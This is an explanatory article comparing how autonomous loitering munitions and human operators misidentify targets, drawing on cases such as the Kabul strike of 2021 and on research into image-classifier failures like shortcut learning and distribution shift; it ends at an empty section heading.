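# How Target-Selection Errors in Autonomous Loitering Munitions Differ from Human Error

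## How a loitering munition selects a target, and what counts as an error

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can stay over an area before it strikes. It can take off before a target has been found, whereas a guided missile is normally fired at something its crew has already located. This makes it useful against targets that hide, move or appear only briefly. Israel Aerospace Industries began developing one of the earliest, the Harpy, in the 1980s as a weapon against air-defence radars. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined 24 models that at least 16 states have acquired. The early models were large and targeted radars. Since the early 2010s manufacturers have moved towards models small infantry units can carry, and 14 of the 24 can take a fragmentation warhead for use against people.

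Some loitering munitions can select their own targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With an operator-designated weapon, a person chooses the specific target, even if software guides the final approach. A weapon that navigates automatically is not necessarily autonomous in this sense. All 24 models appear to have some automated navigation, but manufacturers advertise that a person stays in control of the strike for most of them.

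In ordinary usage, "autonomous" has a looser meaning. The US Defense Department has its own definitions in a directive on autonomous weapons, but Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "no one can agree" on what the term means. Manufacturers apply the word to navigation, tracking and target selection, so a brochure is a poor guide to whether a person or the munition chooses the target.

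### One mission, step by step

Before launching a munition meant to find and destroy enemy howitzers by camera, people set the target category (the class of object or signal it is to attack), the area it may search and the time it may spend there. The category has to be something a sensor can check. The munition identifies targets with a classifier, which is software that assigns sensor data to a category and scores each assignment. Engineers trained the classifier on pictures, and it can only test how closely an object resembles them. If part of what the commander means by "enemy howitzer" doesn't show in an image, such as who owns the gun, people have to account for it when they choose the area and time.

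Once the munition reaches its search area, its software marks parts of the image that may be objects of interest, a step called detection. A classifier then scores each object, and the software treats it as a target if the score is above a set confidence threshold. Suppose the munition passes over a howitzer that scores 0.81 and a lorry loaded with pipes that scores 0.62. With the threshold at 0.6, the software treats both as targets. At 0.7 it selects only the howitzer, and at 0.85 it selects neither and the munition flies on. Someone chose the threshold before launch, quite possibly an engineer who will never be on the battlefield.

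If several objects qualify, the software applies a further rule, such as choosing the nearest or the most valuable. It then tracks the chosen object as both the object and the munition move. The mission ends in a strike or an abort. An abort can happen because the software loses track of the object, the signal disappears or the permitted time runs out. People made decisions throughout this process, but always about a class of objects rather than a particular howitzer or lorry.

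In the same mission with an operator-designated weapon, the operator watches the video, decides that one of the vehicles is an enemy howitzer, and marks it. Software may then take over the tracking and the final dive. Most of the models that Bode and Watts studied are advertised with an abort function that lets the operator call off the strike if, for instance, a civilian walks into view.

| Step | Autonomous weapon | Operator-designated weapon |
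|---|---|---|
| Category, area, time limit | People, before launch | People, before launch; the operator can redirect the flight |
| Search and detection | Software | Operator, often with help from software |
| Classification | Classifier | Operator |
| Threshold test | Software, at a value people set earlier | The operator's own judgement of how sure is sure enough |
| Choice of the specific object | Software | Operator |
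| Tracking | Software | Operator, or software after the operator marks the target |
| Strike or abort | Software, unless a supervisor with a working link steps in | Operator while the link holds, software after that |

Some manufacturers describe a weapon that is harder to classify, because its software proposes a target and its operator only has to approve it. The weapon counts as operator-designated by definition, since a person still makes the choice. But Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting may make this sort of human control "more nominal than meaningful", and an operator who approves everything the software proposes would add very little to its selection.

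### Radar-seeking munitions

Harpy, the usual example of an autonomous loitering munition, has a simple selection step. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, describe a weapon with a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. It flies to its loitering area and searches for radio frequencies its users specified beforehand. If it finds a match, it can home in on the source without immediate supervision. It carries no camera. If the radar crew switches the radar off, the munition aborts the attack and resumes circling.

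The category is narrow because an air-defence radar emits an identifiable radio signal, and most objects on a battlefield do not. Targeting that signal avoids many, but not all, of the misidentifications that occur with a camera. The signal also does not show who is standing beside the antenna.

A later variant, the Mini Harpy, has both a radio seeker and a camera. It can reportedly make fully autonomous attacks on targets that emit radio signals, while a person uses the camera to guide it to targets that don't. This may be because the designers trusted a match on radio frequency more than a match on appearance.

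Much less is known about how armies have used Harpy than about how it works. The manufacturer advertises it as "fully autonomous", and Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on that country, also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the government side in breach of the embargo. Yet Bode and Watts, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, write that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. Harpy's decades of service since the 1990s therefore provide far less evidence about autonomous selection than one would expect.

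### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance, which many people call last-mile autonomy, is software that steers the weapon to a target a person has already chosen. According to advertising for the American Switchblade, the operator designates a target and the munition follows it even if it moves. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and says in the same sentence that it strikes operator-designated targets. The Polish Warmate's "fully autonomous attack mode" also works on targets someone has selected.

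On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, the software company Auterion had one operator command three armed drones against three separate targets. Auterion (2026) presented this as a first for combat drone swarms. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and the drones then found their own way to the targets. By this account, which is the company's, a person chose all three targets, but an operator handling three at once has less attention for each.

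The war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to want software of this kind. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, often close to the target, but a drone that can finish the approach alone may still hit what its pilot marked. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, an Italian news report, mentions that several cheap Ukrainian attack drones are already gaining on-board AI. That term covers both software that follows a vehicle the pilot has marked and software that picks the vehicle. Only the second kind makes a weapon autonomous, so the report does not show whether these drones are autonomous.

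Terminal guidance can also fail. The tracker can lose the marked vehicle behind trees and resume on a different one, and the munition then hits something nobody chose. But a person has already judged what the target was, and an error in that judgement is an ordinary human error.

### Selection by camera

A camera-based autonomous weapon has to identify objects by their appearance, as a human operator does in terminal guidance. At least eight of the 24 models that Bode and Watts studied are advertised or otherwise described as having some form of target or object recognition. They could not verify these claims from public material, and recognition software may be there only to help an operator.

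The most famous case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition with rotors, made by STM. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that during fighting in 2020, supply convoys and retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and press discussion of killer robots followed.

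People often read more into the passage than it states. The word "or" leaves open which weapon did what, and the remark about programming describes only what the munitions could do. The panel's account of the campaign identifies no strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and no victim of such a strike. STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, responded in July 2021 that the company's autonomous technology is "mostly used for navigation purposes", which the trade press reported as a denial that the weapon could strike autonomously.

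The denial is not very satisfying either, because "mostly" leaves room for other uses. Bode and Watts count the Kargu-2 among the eight models with advertised or described target recognition, and it is one of only two models in their sample for which they found any reference to AI (the other is the Russian Lancet-3). Both accounts may be true if the munition had a selection mode that its users in Libya left off. Wreckage can't settle the question because it doesn't show which mode was running. The Libyan case is best treated as unproven, and it isn't a usable example of a machine's targeting error because nobody can say that a machine did the targeting.

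Much more is public about a demonstration that the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors held at Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026. It included a drone from the company's Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, with on-board software by Scaleout Systems of Uppsala. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the mission parameters and pressed a button to start the mission. The drone then found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by throughout and did not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

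Simpler descriptions of autonomous weapons leave out how targets are ranked. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, a short company description, distinguishes the model that classifies targets from the logic that selects among them according to mission requirements and live data. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ* likewise reports that the software worked from priorities set in advance. A weapon of this design could therefore recognise every vehicle correctly and still attack one its commander would have left alone, because the priorities were badly chosen for that day.

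The demonstration is thin evidence about errors. BAE's own release on the event does not mention the strike, as TechRadar points out. Tom's Hardware and RBC-Ukraine both relay reporting by Ars Technica, so the number of articles is little guide to the number of witnesses. The software chose a target without help from the ground, but the data link stayed up throughout, so the flight did not test what happens when the link is lost and the standby pilot cannot intervene. Tom's Hardware adds that no procurement order or combat use has followed. And one success in one flight is too little evidence to distinguish a weapon that errs one time in fifty from one that errs one time in three.

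### What counts as an error

Misidentification means mistaking an object or person for something else, which both people and classifiers do. A false alarm is a non-target that the system labels as a target, like the lorry full of pipes at a threshold of 0.6. A missed target is a real target that the system fails to label as one, like the howitzer at a threshold of 0.85.

Let *s* be the classifier's score for an object and *t* the threshold, so that an object passes as a target when *s* ≥ *t*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when the object is not a target, and the miss rate is the probability that *s* < *t* when it is. Raising *t* reduces false alarms but increases misses. Reducing both rates at once requires a classifier that better separates the scores of targets from those of non-targets, or a different sensor. A claim that a system is "95 per cent accurate" therefore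 means little unless it specifies the objects tested and the threshold used.

The outcome that matters most to people on the ground is an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend to attack. A false alarm causes this harm only if the munition goes on to strike. It may instead lose track of the lorry, or a supervisor may call off the attack. An unintended engagement can also happen without a false alarm, for example if the tracker slips from one vehicle to the next, or if the classifier correctly identifies a howitzer that the commander's own side captured last week. Missed targets add to the risk because a munition that passes over the real howitzer keeps searching, and every further object it examines is another chance for a false alarm.

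Error in this sense means failing to do what the users wanted. Whether a strike is lawful is a separate question, governed by international humanitarian law, which regulates conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what fighters may attack. If a commander sets the target category to "any lorry" over a road full of refugees and the munition destroys a lorry, it has made no error, because the strike did what its user asked. If the strike was unlawful, the fault lies in the order, and with a better classifier the munition would only have carried out that order more reliably. A munition that misclassifies an ambulance as an armoured vehicle and hits it has made an error, but whether anyone broke the law depends on other things, such as the precautions they took.

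Critics and defenders of these weapons often address different questions on this point. Bode and Watts want states to prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting human beings and to keep them out of populated areas. Those rules would limit what users may order the weapons to do, so even a large improvement in accuracy would not answer the case for the rules. Likewise, a weapon that perfectly carries out an unlawful order is not evidence that the machine makes mistakes.

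### Four questions for comparing errors

Counting errors alone is a poor way to compare a munition with a human operator, because two systems can have the same rate of unintended engagements and still need quite different safeguards. It also helps to ask what triggers an error, whether it repeats, whether a person would notice it, and whether anyone can stop it in time.

The trigger is the condition that causes the error. An operator may go wrong because the light is poor or because someone on the radio has just reported enemy armour. A classifier may go wrong because the scenery differs from what it was trained on. According to TecnoAndroid, Andreas Hellander, the chief executive of Scaleout, told reporters that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. A planner who knows the trigger can avoid it, so a trigger that nobody can describe beforehand is worse than one that is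 frequent but familiar.

How often errors repeat determines how much a second munition helps when the first one fails. A classifier with fixed software returns the same score for the same input, and so does every copy of it. Real scenes never repeat exactly, so in practice the copies only tend to make the same errors. People also repeat errors, particularly when they share training or a false report. A comparison of munitions with people therefore has to establish how strongly one failure predicts the next in each.

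Whether a person would notice a misidentified target depends on the image as much as on the person. A supervisor can catch the error if the software has labelled a tractor as a tank but any viewer can see that it is a tractor. If the tractor looks like a tank to people as well, supervision adds delay without catching the error.

Noticing a mistaken target helps only if there is time and a means to act. In the ALMA flight, at most about 120 seconds remained after the search for everything else, including the approach. A standby pilot with a live link might well have used that time to intervene, but could not have done so if the link had been jammed. Harpy can abort an attack by itself, but it does so when the radar stops transmitting, and a radar that Harpy's users never meant to hit may keep transmitting until the munition arrives.

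## How human operators misidentify targets

Human operators often misidentify targets because of their expectations rather than their eyesight. A crew that expects an attack tends to interpret small, unclear figures on a screen or a distant ridge as the enemy. Much of the public evidence comes from US operations in Afghanistan and Iraq.

### How often misidentification is the cause

In a 2018 paper for the research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis, an analyst of US military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In these cases, soldiers or aircrew aimed at civilians they mistook for a military target. In Lewis's analysis, misidentification was as common a cause as hitting bystanders near a valid target, which many people assume accounts for most civilian casualties in war.

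Lewis gives no sample size for this figure, which describes how civilians came to harm. It isn't an error rate because it leaves out the occasions when an operator correctly fired or held back. Misidentification could account for the same share of civilian casualties for an operator who fires wrongly ten times in a thousand decisions as for one who does so ten times in a hundred. These data therefore don't provide a human false-alarm rate to compare with a classifier's.

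According to CNA, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent, in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. At Nasiriyah on 23 March, A-10 attack aircraft attacked a company of US marines at least eight times after the pilots heard that no friendly forces were north of a certain bridge. CNA puts the toll at 10 marines or more, so this one false report may explain over half of the 19 casualties.

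### How a crew arrives at the wrong target

On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, a mountainous Afghan province, saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. The soldiers had come under attack from fighters every day for a week and expected another attack that day. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four, aged 6 to 17. The soldiers had counted one person too few. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

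The soldiers saw most of the details correctly, including the girls' bare heads and metal tools. But a sickle looks much like a rifle at that distance, and after a week of attacks the soldiers readily took what they couldn't make out as a threat.

A crew may also check its first impression and still misidentify a target because it trusts a wrong answer over what it sees. Near Basra on 28 March 2003, two A-10 pilots noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the coloured panel that marks friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who replied that the convoy was well clear of friendly forces. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, the type of target they expected. They also had less time to look again because they wanted to spare civilians by striking before the convoy reached a village. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier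 and wounded four.

Adding observers can make misidentification worse if they do not share what they see. Early on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew spent about three and a half hours following two vehicles in Uruzgan province that it assumed were carrying fighters towards a US special forces team. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and drew away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. Imagery analysts watching the same video at another site reported children. But they could reach the team only through the Predator crew, whose own descriptions were more aggressive, and the team never learned of the analysts' reports of children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear.

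Fatigue is harder to isolate. One official inquiry that mentions it examined the attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan where a drone killed three soldiers on 28 January 2024. The attack looked at first like a case of mistaken identity. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) relayed a preliminary account from anonymous officials that the defenders may have confused the drone with an American one returning to base.

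The Army's later investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, did not confirm this. Nobody assessed an unknown object that appeared on the radar while the watch team was following the friendly drone in to land. Team members remembered only two objects that they had dismissed as birds or as too distant to matter. Tower 22 is therefore better evidence of distraction than of misidentification. The investigators listed "cumulative exhaustion" among the causes, and the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight. But they also blamed poor training, confusion over roles, and radars that could not classify drones, so we can't tell from this case how much exhaustion contributed.

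### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The best-documented case of a crew convincing itself that it had found a valid target is a US drone strike during the evacuation of Kabul. Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had attacked the airport and killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. Presenting the first official findings, General Kenneth McKenzie said his forces had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A recurring detail was that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

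At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. Two men got out and received a bag from a third. Up to six Reaper drones had been watching the compound, and the strike cell (the team that would decide whether to attack) now had them follow the car. At 9:35 it reached a second compound, which housed an office of the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs there. Around the same time, a report came in that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the men loaded the car with items the watchers took for explosives.

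At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. A man walked up to it, and the people watching took him for an accomplice. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The original lead was good. According to McKenzie, militants fired rockets at the airport from the first compound less than a day later. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led a second investigation. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. Said concluded that the intelligence was probably correct, but he told reporters, in remarks carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the inference that it referred to "that house and that car" was wrong. He blamed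 execution errors combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief.

A little arithmetic shows why eight hours of watching did not correct the mistake. In probability theory, new evidence should change the odds of a belief as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

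Aid workers load cars, carry bags and drop off colleagues about as often as bombers do, if not more often, so the ratio for each observation is close to 1 and the odds that the driver is a bomber should barely move. If a crew instead treats each observation as twice as likely to come from a bomber, eight of them multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256. Odds of 1 to 100 then become better than 5 to 2 in favour. These numbers are invented, but the military's own files contain similar interpretations. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* quotes a New York Times review of 66 partly redacted pages, in which analysts took the "careful handling and size" of a package as a sign of explosives and the driver's "erratic route" as an attempt to avoid surveillance.

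Even the explosion seemed to confirm the belief that the car held a bomb. The fireball was much larger than a Hellfire missile should produce, and the strike cell reported a secondary explosion. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but when answering questions he then spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are fair. The strike cell had hours to watch the car but not the days it would have needed to learn what was normal for the people in it, and it fired within about two minutes of the car stopping near the airport. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, CBS News reported, but nobody noticed the child at the time. Said, who later found the child, had weeks to review data that the strike cell had to absorb "in a matter of hours", as he put it in Coffee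 or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

### When every input agrees

A second source is the usual protection against one bad observation, but *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case in which this failed. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers, looking through high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

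If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. That may rise to almost one time in ten if a single false belief causes all their errors. Ramos's sources were probably closer to the second case. Men who know from intercepts that the enemy is near will tend to see the enemy when something moves, and a gunner who has heard the snipers' report isn't judging independently of it. The intercepts may still have been accurate, since an enemy can be nearby but not where the snipers are looking.

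Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting a machine make the decision. But by his own account, every input he had supported the same conclusion, so the software would have had little to flag. It would have needed information his inputs lacked, such as a reliable position for every friendly soldier on the ridge.

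### Errors that many crews share

The record suggests that human targeting errors recur across people and incidents, which makes them harder to contrast with machine errors than random slips would be. In Uruzgan in 2010 and again in Kabul in 2021, communication broke down between the people handling the surveillance and the people deciding on the strike. The New York Times examined the US military's own files on civilian casualties and found repeated cases of confirmation bias. In one example, civilians hurried towards a freshly bombed site to rescue others, and the people watching mistook them for Islamic State fighters.

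Said advised against generalising from Kabul. He called the strike "very unique" because the team had to act quickly in a high-threat environment, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. His caution is reasonable for one strike, but he also recommended new procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission and a review of how crews check for civilians, as Janes reported. These measures would be of little use unless the same errors were likely to happen again.

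CNA's history of the war in Afghanistan also suggests shared causes. After a strike at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the international force changed its guidance and training. The changes included more effort before an operation to establish what normal life in the area looked like. Civilian casualties caused by the force then fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions. Better procedures can only reduce errors that have something in common, but CNA gives no figures for the fall, and other things also changed in those years.

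The triggers of human error are fairly well known. They include a recent attack, a specific warning, an ambiguous image and a threat to friendly troops. Planners can often tell in advance that a crew will face these conditions, but not which person or vehicle the crew will mistake for a target.

People repeat errors, but less exactly than copies of the same software do. Two groups watched the same video of the vehicles in Uruzgan and described it differently. Researchers have measured how far human and machine errors overlap on the same images, and the next section discusses their results. People can also learn from an error by the next day, though armies often don't. US forces in Iraq adopted measures against mistaken shootings at checkpoints and around convoys in 2005, and nobody carried them over to Afghanistan, where the same problem existed.

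Somebody nearby with different knowledge or a different view of the scene could often see the mistake. The analysts in Uruzgan did, and so did the Afghan police beside a US sniper team in February 2010, who recognised the man the snipers had just shot as a local farmer. People who shared the crew's understanding of the scene were much less likely to notice anything wrong.

Whether anyone could stop a mistaken attack in time depended largely on the weapon and on who was in contact with whom. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan broke off their attack partway. At Nasiriyah, the air attacks went on for about 20 minutes before anyone realised the targets might be marines. The Kabul strike used a single missile, and no one with doubts was in a position to stop it.

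### The argument that machines could err less

Given this record, some people argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known version of this argument since the 2000s. He argues that a robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait and look again until it is sure of the target. It also feels no fear or anger, and its designers may be able to keep it from interpreting new information to fit a conclusion it has already reached.

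Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, adopts a test from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who ask whether a machine poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. He rejects perfection as the standard because human soldiers fall short of it. He doesn't claim that machines are already safer, and argues that the answer depends on the setting. Software may easily distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but have trouble distinguishing an insurgent without a uniform from a resident who keeps a gun for self-defence.

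Armies already use remotely piloted drones, which can watch a target for hours with good cameras and no risk to a crew. Yet CNA reports that in Afghanistan the rate of civilian casualty incidents for drones was ten times that of crewed aircraft. It attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information, and cautions that the finding applies to one period and one setting. Removing the crew from danger is therefore not enough to make strikes safer. Because people chose the targets, the figure does not show that autonomous weapons would do badly.

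Operators who are safe themselves may still hurry a decision because the danger is often to somebody else. The Reaper crews over Kabul were in no danger from the Corolla, but they believed that thousands of people at the airport were. In Kunar, a munition circling above the ridge could have waited for a better view of the sickles, but a commander might not have let it wait, because the soldiers at the post expected an attack at any moment.

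A second look helps only if it can change the conclusion. In Kabul, each new observation strengthened the operators' mistaken belief. Software with a fixed threshold would have the advantage of not developing a theory about the driver, but it might not recognise evidence against its choice. The pilots in Uruzgan stopped because of the colour of people's clothes, which a classifier trained to find vehicles might have no category for.

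*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control and certification, sorts past human errors by how uncertain the situation was. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 should have been a low-uncertainty strike, since the intended target was known and did not move. An autonomous weapon would probably not have prevented it, because the planners had picked the wrong building. The article contrasts this with targets that appear suddenly on or near a battlefield, as when US fighters shot down two US helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. It considers such engagements beyond autonomous weapons for now. This limitation is especially relevant to loitering munitions, which are bought in large part to attack such targets.

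CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people or objects that nobody meant to attack. It adds that if autonomous weapons hit unintended targets less often, the law might require states to use them as a feasible precaution to protect civilians. The comparison would need records of both correct decisions and mistakes, from similar missions against similar targets. No such records are public yet for autonomous loitering munitions.

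## How image classifiers misidentify targets

An image classifier's mistakes come largely from its training pictures. They also come from the way it calculates scores, which can be high for an object unlike anything in those pictures. The usual causes of human error, such as expecting an attack or remembering last week's fighting, don't affect it.

### From pixels to a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which process these numbers in a long series of simple calculations called layers. The early layers detect edges and spots. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a wheel, a gun barrel or a patch of gravel, and the last layer uses the patterns to calculate a score for each category.

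Engineers train the network on thousands of labelled images instead of writing rules about which patterns matter. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's calculations so that the correct category scores higher. The network can learn any pattern that helps to separate the categories in those images, because the procedure can't distinguish a pattern that belongs to a howitzer from one that belongs to the field where someone photographed it.

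Before it produces scores, the network computes a raw total, *z*, for each category. The total rises with every pattern that counts in the category's favour. A common formula called softmax then converts the totals into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score for a category = e^z for that category ÷ sum of e^z over all categories

Suppose the categories are howitzer, lorry and tank, and a real howitzer gets totals of 4, 1 and 0. The three values of e^z are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the score for howitzer is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 0.94. The munition then passes over an irrigation machine, which was in none of the training images. A few of its patterns resemble a howitzer's, and it gets totals of 2, −1 and −2. Each total is 2 lower than before, so every category fits less well, but the score for howitzer is still 0.94 because softmax depends only on the differences between the totals. A category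 can therefore score high despite fitting poorly, as long as the others fit much worse.

An unfamiliar object can even score higher than a real target. If long straight edges count towards "howitzer", a trailer carrying a very long pipe may have more of that pattern than any howitzer in the training set. Totals of 8, 2 and 0 would give the trailer a howitzer score of 0.997. Training corrected the totals only for the training images, so the totals can be extreme for objects very unlike those images.

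Designers can add a category for "none of these", or score each category separately so that all the scores can be low at once. Both measures help, but engineers still have to supply examples of things that aren't targets, and they can't photograph everything a munition might fly over.

### Surroundings as a clue

Training sets often contain accidental clues to the right answer. If an army photographs enemy howitzers in fields and lorries on roads, a network can label most of the photographs correctly by distinguishing fields from roads. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

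Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well a network could identify vehicles in radar images from the surrounding ground alone. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft collects, so it works at night and in bad weather. For more than 25 years, the main test of SAR vehicle recognition has been MSTAR, a US collection of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1 per cent of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It was still correct 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

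This flaw has been known since at least 2004, when researchers pointed out that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground, so a classifier can identify a vehicle from the ground around it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger collection that was meant to be more realistic, with images of 40 types of civilian vehicle recorded by a drone in five kinds of terrain. With the vehicle removed from these images, Shaya's network could still use the ground to identify the vehicle's type 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for the whole image and 2.5 per cent for guessing.

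Shaya trained separate networks on the blanked images, so these figures show how much information the surroundings contain, not whether a network relies on it when the vehicle is in the picture. Networks given only the vehicle also did well, scoring 98.5 per cent on MSTAR and 87.3 per cent on ATRNet-STAR. An experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, is better evidence that networks rely on the surroundings. When they removed the ground from the test images, the accuracy of a network already trained on whole MSTAR images fell from 98 to 33 per cent.

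A specialised network also relied on the ground around the vehicle. SARATR-X, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched Shaya's ordinary network on whole images. When the vehicle was removed from the images, SARATR-X was four to six percentage points more accurate, so it was better at using the ground. A buyer comparing the two networks' standard scores would have seen almost no difference.

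People, like classifiers, use surroundings to identify targets. The strike cell in Kabul judged the white Corolla partly by the compound where it had stopped. But a person who can't see a vehicle knows that there is none to identify, while Shaya's networks still output a vehicle label, and it was correct often enough to make them seem reliable.

### Unfamiliar terrain, angles and weather

Shortcuts stop working when the surroundings change. Such a change is one form of distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it processes in use. In another test, Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 per cent of the time on new images from the same terrain, but only 22.8 per cent of the time in a factory, a city and a wood. A network trained on the vehicle alone was right 30.8 per cent of the time in those new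 settings, so including the background in training had reduced accuracy there.

The background was only part of the problem, since the network without it still lost 64 percentage points in the new terrain. Some ground remained visible because Shaya left a square around each vehicle that was wider than most of the vehicles. Terrain also changes the image of the vehicle itself. *ATRNet-STAR* describes how buildings and roadside trees hide vehicles in radar shadow, and how trees in a wood add their own echoes to a vehicle's.

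A munition would probably not do as badly as 22.8 per cent suggests. Shaya's network had to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle, so mistaking one small car for another counted as an error. A munition that searches for howitzers could make that mistake without harming anyone. But the test was too easy in one respect, because it left out vehicles so well hidden that nobody could label them, and a munition would still fly over such vehicles on a battlefield.

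The viewing angle matters almost as much. A munition circling at a distance views a vehicle from the side, then increasingly from above as it dives. Shaya trained networks on images taken at one or more angles below the horizontal and tested them on images taken at other angles. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

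Training on more viewing angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. For vehicles seen from 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees was right 71.0 per cent of the time. Replacing half of its images with ones from 15 degrees cut this to 63.9 per cent. A manufacturer's claim to have trained on many angles is therefore less informative than the number of images close to the munition's attack angle. Planners can find out the training angles and the attack angle before launch, so a gap between them is one of the more predictable causes of machine error.

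One reported military case involves Project Maven, a US programme that has used software to find objects in drone video since 2017. ARI, a US advocacy group, wrote in 2026 that Maven's training images at first came mainly from American operations in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the US military tried to use Maven to follow refugees there, it was of little use, and its developers needed satellite images of Ukraine to retrain it. ARI bases this account on a podcast interview and gives no accuracy figures, so the case shows that the problem occurs in practice but not how large it was.

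There is much less public evidence about the effects of season and weather. Snow can hide the ground and a vehicle's outline, and it changes the temperature differences that a thermal camera records. Most of the radar images in the ATRNet-STAR dataset come from dry nights with little wind, so results from it provide little evidence about rain or snow.

A classifier trained on intact tanks may miss one that has lost its turret, or give a burnt-out wreck a high score and waste a munition on it. These errors are hard to test for. Researchers often simulate a partly hidden vehicle by blanking out part of the image, but *ATRNet-STAR* notes that real obstructions look different. Simulated damage may likewise not look like real damage.

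Poor sensor quality may do less harm than new terrain. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred a standard set of distorted pictures of everyday objects. The accuracy of a large network called OpenCLIP fell from 78 to 72 per cent, which matched the average for people viewing the same pictures without the blur. But sensors can fail in other ways, and a distant vehicle is harder to recognise than an everyday object that fills the picture.

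### Objects that fit no category

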